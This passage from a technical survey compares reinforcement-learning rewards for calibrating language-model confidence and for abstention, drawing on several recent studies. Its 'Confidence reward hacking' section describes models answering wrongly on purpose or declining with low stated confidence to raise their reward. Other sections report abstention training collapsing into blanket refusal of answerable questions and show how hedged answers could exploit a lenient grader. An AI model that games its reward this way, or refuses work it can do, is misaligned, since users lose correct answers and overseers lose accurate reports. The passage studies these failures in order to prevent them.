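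| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the binary reward assigned near-certainty to almost every answer. Its error of 0.37 is the same as that of a model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence. RLCR cut the error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

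The confidence is less informative than that fall suggests. A model that output "62%" after every answer would have a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. The AUROC of 0.69 is a better measure of how much the confidence helps the user. It is clearly better than the 0.5 of uninformative confidence, but the model still often assigns more confidence to a wrong answer than to a correct one.

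On the six other tests, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the binary model. Its AUROC barely changed, so its ranking of answers transferred better than its stated percentages. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The sum should be at most 1 when only one answer can be right. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tests, which confirms that the model remained overconfident there.

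Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result. The average error on three mathematics tests was 0.26 with the binary reward and 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same, at 72.9% and 72.7%. The separate classifier matched RLCR's error on these tests and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Outside mathematics, the classifier had a higher error than RLCR, 0.33 compared with 0.25.

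A warm-up on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's AUROC in mathematics to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The reward matters more than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its HotpotQA error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the binary model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The gain also varies by model. RLCR lowered the error from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B, and the AUROC was only 0.58 with both.

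### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A developer can also avoid deliberate errors by not letting the confidence reward affect the answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Training followed these steps:

1. The model answers the question, and the answer stays fixed from then on.
2. In a separate step, the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10.
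3. A grader checks the answer, and the confidence earns a log score. The researchers clip the confidence just short of 0 and 1, because the log of zero is undefined, and scale the reward to lie between −1 and 1. A malformed response earns −3.
4. The algorithm updates the model using only the text of the confidence.

In this setup, the model can't earn points by answering badly, so the log score needs no correctness reward. It also doesn't learn to answer better. Before training, the model got 63% of TriviaQA questions right, with a calibration error of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report substantially better calibration after training, including on tasks the model wasn't trained on.

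Damani and colleagues tested a similar separation with the Brier score. They started from their binary-trained HotpotQA model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, so the separation prevented the collapse to zero. The error was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, far below RLCR's 0.69. The model may have learned little more than its average success rate. But RLCR started from the base model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether joint training or the different starting point made its confidence more informative.

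Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO estimates a response's expected reward with a separate network, called the critic, whereas GRPO uses a group average. When the reward is for correctness, the critic already learns to predict the chance of success by minimising a squared error. Wu and colleagues used the critic's output directly as the confidence and found it a strong baseline, though this confidence comes from a separate network rather than the model's own text.

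Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with their methods. They then measured how much a model's ratio of correct to wrong answers improves over its ratio when it answers everything, averaged over all thresholds. On a hard mathematics test, the logarithm of this improvement was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. Because each model has its own baseline, a small model can score higher than a larger one without giving more correct answers.

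### Confidence reward hacking

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the term confidence reward hacking for answering wrongly on purpose, or declining, with a low stated confidence. They work out which rewards make this unprofitable. Let a correct answer earn f(q) and a wrong one g(q), both smooth functions. Honesty is optimal if one function h(q), never positive, satisfies

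f′(q) = (q − 1)h(q) and g′(q) = q h(q).

An honest model's expected reward is then pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), and its slope simplifies to f(p) − g(p). More accuracy therefore means more reward as long as a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Because f − g has slope −h(q), it can only grow with q, so the designer needs to check this condition only at the lowest confidence. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting these conditions is a weighted average over answering thresholds, plus a fixed amount for each outcome.

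They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on four sets of questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and lists the easiest and hardest questions separately where the paper divides them. "HotpotQA, gaps" is a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. The weights are how much the reward for correctness counts relative to the scoring rule.

| Reward | Big-Math, easy / hard | DeepMath, easy / hard | HotpotQA, gaps, easy / hard | HotpotQA |
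|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 95.4 / 32.3 | 53.1 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier, weight 0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier, weight 0.5 | 95.3 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 95.3 / 31.2 | 51.1 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Log, weight 1 | 93.9 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Log, weight 5.3 | 95.0 / 31.4 | 53.3 / 42.6 | 62.7 / 20.9 | 65.4 |

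Accuracy is close to that of binary training where theory predicts no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. At a weight of 5.3, the log reward creates this incentive only at confidences below about 0.5%, and no hacking appeared. At a weight of 1, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only if p exceeds about 0.65. The Brier reward with a weight of 0.5 breaks even at p = 0.5.

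With the half-weight Brier reward on HotpotQA with gaps, the model kept 84% of its accuracy on easy questions but only 46% on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up mainly where p was low. Late in training, some responses said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Such a response earns zero, like an abstention, so the reward had brought back the option to abstain that the method was meant to remove.

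Under the same reward, the model's accuracy on hard Big-Math problems barely changed, although it solves only about a third of them, but on DeepMath it stopped giving any correct answers. The other questions in the training mix may explain the difference. If p were the same for every question of a given difficulty, answering honestly under this reward would earn 0.87 points on easy Big-Math problems, 0.38 on medium ones and −0.11 on hard ones. The corresponding figures for DeepMath would be 0.03, −0.08 and −0.07, so giving up on every question would probably earn more than answering honestly. This resembles the condition for blanket refusal under a ternary reward. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

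They also tested rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Models generally erred in the direction that the reward penalized less, and binary training produced the most overconfidence. One of these rewards, the direct average of the rewards 1, 0 and −λ, gives q for a correct answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. It offers no incentive to cheat, but accuracy on DeepMath fell to 33.1% on easy questions and 29.2% on hard ones. This is a large exception to Tan and colleagues' description of accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to binary training. An honest answer at p = 0.4 earns only 0.09 points under this reward, compared with 0.16 under RLCR, so the gain from solving hard problems may have been too small to learn from.

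### Adding a confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR then rewards it for being confident. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number, r, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. Their reward starts from RLCR and makes one of two deductions:

- For a correct answer, it deducts 0.4(q − r)², so the two confidences should agree.
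- For a wrong answer, it deducts 0.15r², so the model also loses points for trusting its reasoning.

No grader checks the reasoning during training. Training used Big-Math, and evaluation used six mathematics datasets and six from other fields. Each table cell lists accuracy, calibration error and AUROC.

| Model and tests | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.8% / 0.22 / 0.58 | 56.5% / 0.18 / 0.60 |
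| Qwen2.5-7B, other fields | 46.0% / 0.20 / 0.54 | 47.3% / 0.16 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.0% / 0.16 / 0.76 | 66.1% / 0.15 / 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, other fields | 51.0% / 0.22 / 0.66 | 51.6% / 0.17 / 0.69 |

RL-ARC has the lower error in every row. The differences in accuracy are less convincing, because two of the six mathematics sets contain only 30 problems each but count as much as the others. Three more correct answers on those two sets would account for the gain of 1.7 points.

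Together, the two deductions make the reward slightly improper. At p = 0.5, the model earns the most by stating 47% for the answer and 34% for the reasoning. This understatement never exceeds about three points, but it helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. With only the deduction for wrong answers, a model could avoid any loss by always setting r to zero, and the best answer confidence for it to state would again be p. Yet that version had the lowest error outside mathematics, 0.15. Perhaps writing a low confidence in the reasoning makes a low answer confidence more likely, or the difference is partly chance.

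Results on the individual tests suggest that Qwen2.5-7B learned little under either reward about which problems it would get right. On Big-Math, the RLCR model was right 66% of the time with a calibration error of 0.03, but its Brier score of 0.22 is what it would get by saying "66%" every time. On the easier GSM8K, it was right 90% of the time with a calibration error of 0.24, so its average confidence was also close to 66%. RL-ARC's calibration error on GSM8K was similar, at 0.25. Qwen3-8B's higher AUROC indicates that it distinguished easy problems from hard ones much better.

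Lee and Lee checked whether RL-ARC had merely spread its confidences more widely. They shuffled Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidences among its answers, and the error outside mathematics rose from 0.16 to 0.19, so some of the improvement depends on matching confidences to answers. But the shuffled confidences still had a slightly lower error than RLCR's 0.20, even though they can't help a user decide which answers to trust.

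## Learning to abstain compared with thresholding a confidence

A developer who wants a model to decline uncertain questions can train it to abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Alternatively, the developer can train the model to report a confidence and have the system withhold any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1+λ). The first method fixes the penalty before training. With the second, the developer can change the threshold at any time because it is applied outside the model.

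Suppose a model gives an answer with a confidence of 0.8. At λ = 2 the threshold is 0.67, so the system shows the answer. At λ = 5 the threshold is 0.83, so the system withholds it, without any retraining. If the confidence is accurate, showing the answer at λ = 2 earns 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points on average. But if such answers are right only 60% of the time, showing them earns 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 points on average, and the system should have abstained.

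The inflated confidence does no harm at λ = 5, where the system should withhold the answer either way, or at λ = 1, where it should show the answer either way. The mistake loses points only if the threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.8, or λ between 1.5 and 4. Che and colleagues show that the average loss is at most 1+λ times the average error in the confidence. Here that limit approaches one point per question as λ approaches 4.

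A consistent error like this one is easy to repair. The developer grades some held-out answers, finds that those with a stated confidence of 0.8 are right 60% of the time, and corrects the confidence before applying the threshold. Recalibration can't help if the model gives the same 0.8 to answers that are right 90% of the time and to answers that are right 30% of the time, because no threshold separates them.

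Mohamadi and colleagues derive that, in the ideal case, learning to abstain and thresholding a confidence lead to identical decisions, provided the model gives the same answers under both designs and its confidence is calibrated. They still expect direct training to work better in practice. A confidence has to be accurate along the whole scale, whereas a model trained at one penalty only has to learn whether its chance of being correct is above or below one threshold. On reasoning problems, a model must also decide whether to keep working before it has any answer to rate.

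### Trained abstention ahead on MATH

Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on MATH. They trained one Qwen3.5-4B model in the style of RLCR, which rewards correct answers and accurate stated confidence, and applied a threshold to its stated confidence for each penalty. They compared it with their five models trained to abstain, one per penalty, on the same validation problems as before. The middle columns list the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The last column shows how far ahead the models trained to abstain are, in points per hundred problems.

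| Penalty λ | Threshold | Thresholded confidence | Trained abstention | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7 / 0.0 / 11.3 | 88.5 / 0.1 / 11.4 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 / 5.3 / 7.4 | 87.6 / 6.1 / 6.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 / 13.2 / 5.8 | 85.8 / 8.2 / 6.1 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 / 13.3 / 5.8 | 81.8 / 13.0 / 5.2 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 / 54.7 / 2.6 | 62.9 / 34.4 / 2.8 | +18.6 |

Trained abstention wins as soon as errors cost something, and by a wide margin at λ = 10. The answers that disappear from the third column at each step also reveal how accurate the stated confidence was:

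| Stated confidence | Share of attempts | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5% | 26% |
| 50–67% | 8% | 80% |
| 67–83% | almost none | – |
| 83–91% | 41% | 92% |
| Above 91% | 45% | 94% |

The model was underconfident in two of these bands. At λ = 2 it discarded answers that were right 80% of the time, although 67% would have been enough to keep them. At λ = 10 it discarded the 83–91% band, which was just accurate enough to keep. Lowering the threshold to the next value in the table would have cut trained abstention's lead from 4.4 points to about 1 at λ = 2, and from 18.6 to about 12 at λ = 10. A developer could have found both corrections with a set of graded problems.

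The rest of the abstaining model's lead at λ = 10 probably reflects the confidence model's weaker ranking of its answers. The abstaining model answered 66% of the problems and was right on 95.8% of those, while the confidence model answered 45% and was right on 94.3%. Better calibration alone is unlikely to close that gap.

The flexible threshold brought no benefit on this test. Averaged over the five penalties, the confidence model scored 61.3 points per hundred problems. The λ = 2 abstention model, used unchanged at every penalty, would have scored 64.0 on the same attempts. Even with the two corrected thresholds, the confidence model would have reached only 63.2.

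However, Mohamadi and colleagues used only one confidence model and chose their checkpoints on the same problems they report results on. They acknowledge that a separate test set would have been cleaner. A gap of one or two points could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated, though a 12-point gap probably wouldn't.

### Trained confidence ahead where abstention training collapses

Che and colleagues found the opposite with short trivia questions at λ = 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%. The models that they trained to abstain were soon refusing even the easy questions. For the other design, they made the model answer every one of the same questions. They used a small linear function to compute the confidence from the model's internal state after the question and before the answer. The reward combined the Brier score with a double-weighted reward for correctness. Coverage in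 the table is the share of questions for which the confidence exceeded 82%.

| Model and training | Coverage | Final accuracy | Final Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8,000 steps, three runs | 47% → 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, another optimizer, 3,000 steps, three runs | 47% → 60% | 57% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8,000 steps, one run | 42% → 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

In the first row, accuracy started at 43%. The 7B confidence model passed 80% coverage by step 631, whereas the 7B model trained to abstain answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps.

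These runs are good evidence that a model trained on confidence keeps answering, but weaker evidence that it declines the right questions. The starting coverage of 47% is for easy questions, and the model gets more than 90% of those right. The starting accuracy is only 43%, so that figure presumably includes hard questions too. If the Brier score covers the same questions as the accuracy, reporting 69% confidence on every question would give the 1.5B model a score of 0.21, slightly better than the trained model's 0.22. Reporting 94% every time would give the 7B model 0.055, compared with the trained model's 0.052. The improvement in the Brier score would then come mostly from better answers.

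Che and colleagues say that the 1.5B runs confirm only the direction of the change. Their simulation shows selection more clearly. With a strong internal signal, trained abstention answered no questions, while thresholded confidence answered 44.2% of them, close to the ideal 46.9%.

### Why the two studies disagree

The training mix is the most likely cause. Qwen3.5-4B could already solve about 88% of the MATH problems, so answering everything at λ = 4.5 would have earned about 0.37 points per problem. Che and colleagues deliberately made four fifths of their questions hard. Even after correcting for grading errors, answering everything on that mix would have lost about 2 points per question, so the reward strongly favored refusing.

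On MATH, answering everything loses points overall only when the penalty λ exceeds about 8. Only the λ = 10 run therefore had an overall incentive to refuse, and it was mild, since answering everything would have lost about 0.3 points per problem. On the trivia mix, answering everything would have lost points even at λ = 1.

The estimator, which turns rewards into advantages, probably explains little. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO and Che and colleagues used RLOO, and for a given group size the advantages from these two estimators differ only by a constant factor.

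How the confidence is produced could matter a lot. The MATH model had to write a number, and it almost never wrote one between 67% and 83%, so raising λ from 2 to 5 changed almost nothing. A linear function can output any value, and training on the Brier score can adjust that value directly, without the model first having to sample a better number. But the function read the model's state before the answer existed, so it can be used to estimate how often the model gets such a question right, but not whether this particular attempt went well. That is a small handicap in trivia and could be a large one in mathematics, where the model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another.

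The trivia models also had to choose between answering and refusing with their first symbol, while the MATH models could work on the problem first. To separate these causes, someone would have to train a written confidence on the trivia mix and a linear one on MATH.

### Better answers or better abstention

Two studies from October 2026 compare the designs more directly. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model trained to abstain has a low error rate because of its abstentions or its answers. They adjust the confidence system's threshold until it answers as many questions as the trained model, then compare the two systems' error rates on the questions they answer.

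For example, take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, and let the system withhold 30 answers. If 24 of those were wrong, 16 errors remain among 70 answers, an error rate of 23%. A model trained to abstain might also decline 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong. If training also corrected five other answers, only 11 errors remain and the rate is 16%. It abstains no better than the first system, but it answers better. The general formula for the error rate at coverage c is

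r₀/c − (net corrections)/(cN) − ((1 − c)/c) × (share of declined questions that were originally wrong),

where r₀ is the error rate before either method and N is the number of questions.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, the ternary reward with λ = 1, using three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, the starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. Thresholding the probability that the starting model assigned to its own answer did much worse, at 59.5%. Thresholding semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

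This led to TAPS, which first trains the model with a binary reward for accuracy, then fits a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. At the same answer rate, TAPS had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and 8.1 points below R-Tuning's. The advantage over R-Tuning is substantial, but the one over TruthRL is less certain. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL, and two equally good methods would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in four, even if the comparisons were independent.

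With no penalty, the two kinds of model were equally accurate on MATH, so better answers don't explain the result there. But the gap looks smaller when the models are compared at the same answer rate. At λ = 5, both answered about 87% of the problems, and 6.7% of the confidence model's answers were wrong, compared with 6.0% of the abstaining model's.

Matching the answer rate also removes the hardest part of using a threshold, which is placing the cut-off. A developer who has chosen λ = 5 needs to know which answers are at least 83% likely to be right, and a confidence score that ranks answers perfectly may still misplace the 83% point. TAPS therefore supports thresholding as a way to choose, say, the best 70% of answers, but it doesn't test whether λ/(1+λ) is the right cut-off.

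Zhang and colleagues also report that TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. In Wei and colleagues' own runs, the answer rate fell from 85% to 66% as that reward rose from −0.5 to 0.5. So how much retraining can control the answer rate seems to depend on the setting. Training one model to follow many thresholds is also difficult because strict thresholds leave few examples where the model should answer. In Moon's training data for OLMo 3 7B, answering was the target for only 3.3% of the questions at the 90% threshold.

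### When the questions change

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), the other October study, did test thresholds set by the reward. It used Qwen3-14B and gave 1 − t points for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, with t at 0.65 and 0.85. The simplest system asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the resulting probability on 500 TriviaQA questions. A second system trained a separate selector on 8,000 graded answers and calibrated it the same way.

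On new TriviaQA questions, the selector raised the answer rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector still did better than the simple system but scored below zero, so refusing every question would have been better. Terven and colleagues had kept the TriviaQA calibration, and the selector probably overestimated its accuracy on NQ-Open, as in the opening example, where a confidence of 0.8 really means 0.6.

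They also trained the model itself to abstain, in four variants with three runs each, and found no consistent gain from any of the changes they tested. These results give little evidence about which design is better, because the reinforcement learning used 504 questions while the selector used 2,000, and none of the five comparisons planned in advance was directly between a trained abstainer and the selector.

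### What a stated confidence tracks

Thresholding a written confidence only makes sense if the confidence depends on how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026) questions whether it does in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models first answered questions and stated their confidence, without knowing that a second step would follow. Each model then saw its own answer and chose to keep it or replace it with "I don't know."

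Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well a model's stated confidence predicted its later choice and the correctness of its answer. The AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the later choice than for correctness. For the calibrated probability that the model had assigned to its chosen option, the difference was close to zero. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, this probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62–0.80 compared with 0.51–0.68.

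The gap of 0.16 could arise even if the stated confidence reflected only the chance of being correct. If a model stands by its answer whenever an honest confidence exceeds some cut-off, that confidence predicts the choice perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that the option probability could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This is fairly strong evidence for a separate tendency to commit to an answer. The test is less convincing for reasoning models, because their option probability was often a worse guide to correctness than their stated confidence.

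If a model's written confidence mostly reflects its readiness to stand by an answer, a threshold will reproduce many of the abstentions the model would have chosen anyway, and it won't filter out wrong answers that the model is ready to stand by. Che and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to assume that their findings apply to written confidence.

However, Kumaran tested only off-the-shelf models, and a calibration reward penalises exactly this kind of mismatch. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR raised the AUROC for correctness on HotpotQA from 0.54 to 0.69, with a similar gain on tests outside its training data. So training can tie confidence more closely to correctness, but it may not remove the tendency to commit, since 0.69 is within the range of 0.51–0.77 that Kumaran found in ordinary models on other questions. Running the same two-step test before and after RLCR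 would show whether the gap shrinks.

A probe doesn't rely on the confidence the model writes, but it can only use information that the model's state contains. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained one probe to predict the model's later choice and another to predict correctness, both from the model's state just after it had answered. The choice probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the correctness probe reached only 0.66.

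## Grading errors, hedged answers and long answers

All the rewards described so far assume a grader that can tell whether a response is correct, wrong or an abstention. But graders make mistakes, and some responses, such as "probably Miami" or a biography with two false sentences, fit none of the three classes.

### How graders sort responses

The simplest grader compares text. Mohamadi and colleagues had their model put its solution to a logic puzzle between answer tags. A program compared that text with the reference solution and with "I don't know", and counted anything else as wrong. The same approach works for multiple-choice questions. When testing models on GPQA, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) looked for an exact match with either the correct option or "I don't know".

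Exact matching is too strict for open questions, where "Miami, Florida" should count as a match for "Miami". A rule-based checker can ignore punctuation or accept a list of aliases, but it allows only for differences that its programmer foresaw. Wei and colleagues give an example that most such rules would get wrong. The question is how often the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and the reference answer is a sentence saying that she never has, despite two nominations. The model answered 0, and a judge (a language model that is given the question, the reference and the answer) correctly accepted this.

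Their judge is instructed to treat the reference answer as correct, accept numbers only if they match almost exactly, require lists to contain the same items and reject answers that contradict themselves. It returns only 1 or 0, so abstentions have to be detected separately. This is easy because the model is prompted to write "I don't know" in the box for its final answer. For short answers to PopQA, a set of factual questions, Chen and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 choose between correct, incorrect and abstaining.

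The grader can also mistake refusals for errors. If it does this for a share m of abstentions, abstaining earns −mλ on average and the answering threshold falls from t to t(1 − m). This problem tends to correct itself during training, because refusals in wording the grader recognises earn more and so become more common.

### What grading errors do to the threshold

Suppose the grader marks a share f of correct answers as wrong and a share g of wrong answers as correct. An attempt with success probability p is then marked correct with probability

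p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g = g + (1 − f − g)p.

The model's reward depends on this probability, so answering pays when it exceeds t = λ/(1+λ), the threshold under a perfect grader. If f + g is below 1, that means

p > (t − g)/(1 − f − g).

| Grader | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rejects 5% of correct answers | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Rejects 10% of correct answers | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
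| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Makes both 10% errors | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A grader that wrongly rejects a tenth of correct answers has little effect at λ = 1 but stops all answering at λ = 9. At λ = 9, a model that is right 95% of the time should average 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points per answer. The faulty grader marks only 85.5% of its answers correct, so the model averages −0.45 points and learns to withhold answers worth giving.

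Once f reaches 1/(1+λ), answering no longer has a higher expected reward than abstaining, whatever g is. At the λ = 100 that Mohamadi and colleagues suggest for medical diagnosis, the grader would have to reject fewer than one in 101 correct answers for answering to be worthwhile. Errors in the reference answers count towards that limit, and a better judge can't remove them. Accepting wrong answers does less harm when the penalty is high, because it then lowers the confidence threshold for answering only slightly.

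A developer who has measured f and g can compensate by training with the threshold g + (1 − f − g)t. With f = 10% and g = 0, a model meant to answer only above 90% confidence should be trained with a threshold of 81%, or λ = 4.3 instead of 9. But this works only if the error rates are similar for all questions. A grader may well reject correct names that have several spellings more often than correct years. The model would then learn to abstain when its answers are hard to grade, even if they are likely to be correct. Training may reduce the problem somewhat, since the model can learn the wording that the grader accepts.

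Tan and colleagues list as a limitation that grading errors may also distort a model's stated confidence. Under a Brier reward, the model does best by stating a confidence of g + (1 − f − g)p, where p is the probability that its answer is correct, f is the share of correct answers the grader rejects, and g is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers, a model that is always right learns to state 90% confidence. As long as the error rates are the same everywhere, the ranking of answers by confidence doesn't change, so the developer can correct the stated confidences afterwards using a small set of carefully graded answers, whereas a model trained to abstain would need retraining.

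### TruthRL's choice of grader

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with two different graders, using the ternary reward at λ = 1 both times. The percentages follow from their reported truthfulness scores and error rates.

| Grader during training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.0% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Language-model judge | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

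The difference is more likely due to the rule-based checker rejecting many correct answers than to the judge better capturing partial correctness and nuanced errors, which is the paper's explanation. The judge's score is 1 or 0, so a partly correct answer earns no partial reward.

The shift in the threshold can't easily explain such a complete refusal, because at λ = 1 the checker would have to reject half of all correct answers before abstaining became the better choice on every question. A collapse into blanket refusal requires far fewer rejections. Before training, about 53% of Llama's attempts on the test questions were correct. If the training questions were similar, a checker that rejected only 6% of correct answers would have made answering every question lose points on average, which is one of the conditions for collapse. The model's few remaining answers also suggest a collapse,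 because almost none were right, whereas a stricter threshold should have left its most reliable answers.

Another check by Wei and colleagues concerns evaluation only. They had three judges grade the finished models on CRAG.

| Truthfulness according to | Prompting only | R-Tuning | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3 | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9 | 14.9 | 35.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.5 | 18.0 | 39.7 |

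The ternary model's lead is about the same under all three judges, so it is unlikely to come from exploiting one judge's quirks. The check doesn't show what would happen with a different judge in training, and the three judges may make some of the same grading errors.

The disagreements between Gemma and Qwen give a rough idea of how large grading errors can be. Gemma marked 18.2% of the ternary model's responses as wrong, and Qwen marked 20.2%. If Gemma was always right, Qwen rejected about 3.5% of the correct answers. If Qwen were the training grader, this error rate would raise the confidence threshold for answering only from 0.50 to 0.52 at λ = 1. At a penalty of about 28 or more, however, abstaining would have a higher expected reward than answering at any confidence.

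### Hedged answers

"Probably Miami" gives an answer and expresses doubt about it. None of these studies has a separate class for such responses, so the reward depends on how the grader classifies them. The table shows the possibilities at λ = 1.

| How the grader treats a hedged answer | If right | If wrong | Average at p = 0.3 | Average at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a plain answer | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
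| As an abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As an answer if right, as an abstention if wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the last row, a lenient judge gives "probably Miami" full marks because Miami is correct, and deducts nothing for "probably New York" because the answer expresses uncertainty. A hedged answer then earns p on average, whatever the penalty. This is at least as much as an abstention earns, and more than a plain answer earns unless p is 1. Training would teach the model to put "probably" before every guess, which restores the incentives of a binary reward while the error rate appears to fall.

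Wei and colleagues don't mention hedging in their instructions to the judge. An answer such as "Miami or New York" should fail because it doesn't match the reference, while "probably Miami" would most likely count as a plain answer. Mohamadi and colleagues grade only the text in the answer tags or the box, so a model can express any amount of doubt in its reasoning without affecting its reward. Both approaches prevent a model from raising its reward by hedging, but that includes hedges that would help the user.

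To encourage useful hedging, a developer could reward hedged answers separately, such as 0.75 if the answer is right and −0.25 if it is wrong. A hedged answer then earns p − 0.25 on average, where p is the probability that it is right. If a plain answer earns 2p − 1 on average and abstaining earns 0, the model does best by abstaining when p is below 0.25, hedging when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and answering plainly when it is above 0.75. RLCR gives the same rewards for a stated confidence of 50%, so "probably" becomes one level on a coarse confidence scale.

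A similar ambiguity arises when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with near-zero confidence. The answer depends on whether the grader treats "not enough information" as correct.

### Malformed answers

A response that runs past the length limit or omits the answer tags doesn't fit the three classes either. Mohamadi and colleagues deduct 0.5λ, an amount that grows with the penalty, because they want the model to prefer a wrong but readable answer to a wrong and unreadable one. At λ = 20, the two rewards are −20 and −30, whereas a fixed deduction of half a point would make them −20 and −20.5, which are hard to tell apart.

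These figures imply that an unreadable answer loses 1.5λ in total, because it also counts as wrong. That raises the threshold much more than the deduction alone would. If one attempt in ten is malformed but no abstention is, the readable attempts at λ = 1 have to be right 58% of the time, instead of 50%, for answering to match the expected reward of abstaining. Above λ = 6, abstaining has the higher expected reward even if every readable attempt is right.

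At λ = 0 the deduction disappears, and malformed answers become more common. On MATH they made up 1.59% of responses at λ = 0, 0.21% at λ = 1 and 0.11% or less at higher penalties. The published error rates include these malformed answers. When λ rose from 0 to 1, the error rate fell by 5.2 points, but about 1.4 of those points, roughly a quarter of the apparent gain in caution, came from better formatting rather than from recognising uncertain answers.

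### What a reward for long answers encourages

A biography may contain twenty claims, some correct and some wrong, and leave out others because the model was unsure. The natural extension of the ternary reward gives 1 point for each correct claim, −λ for each wrong one and nothing for a claim left out. Including a claim then raises the expected reward only if its probability of being correct exceeds the usual threshold of λ/(1+λ). Many researchers instead reward the share of claims that are correct, or give 1 point only if the whole response is free of errors.

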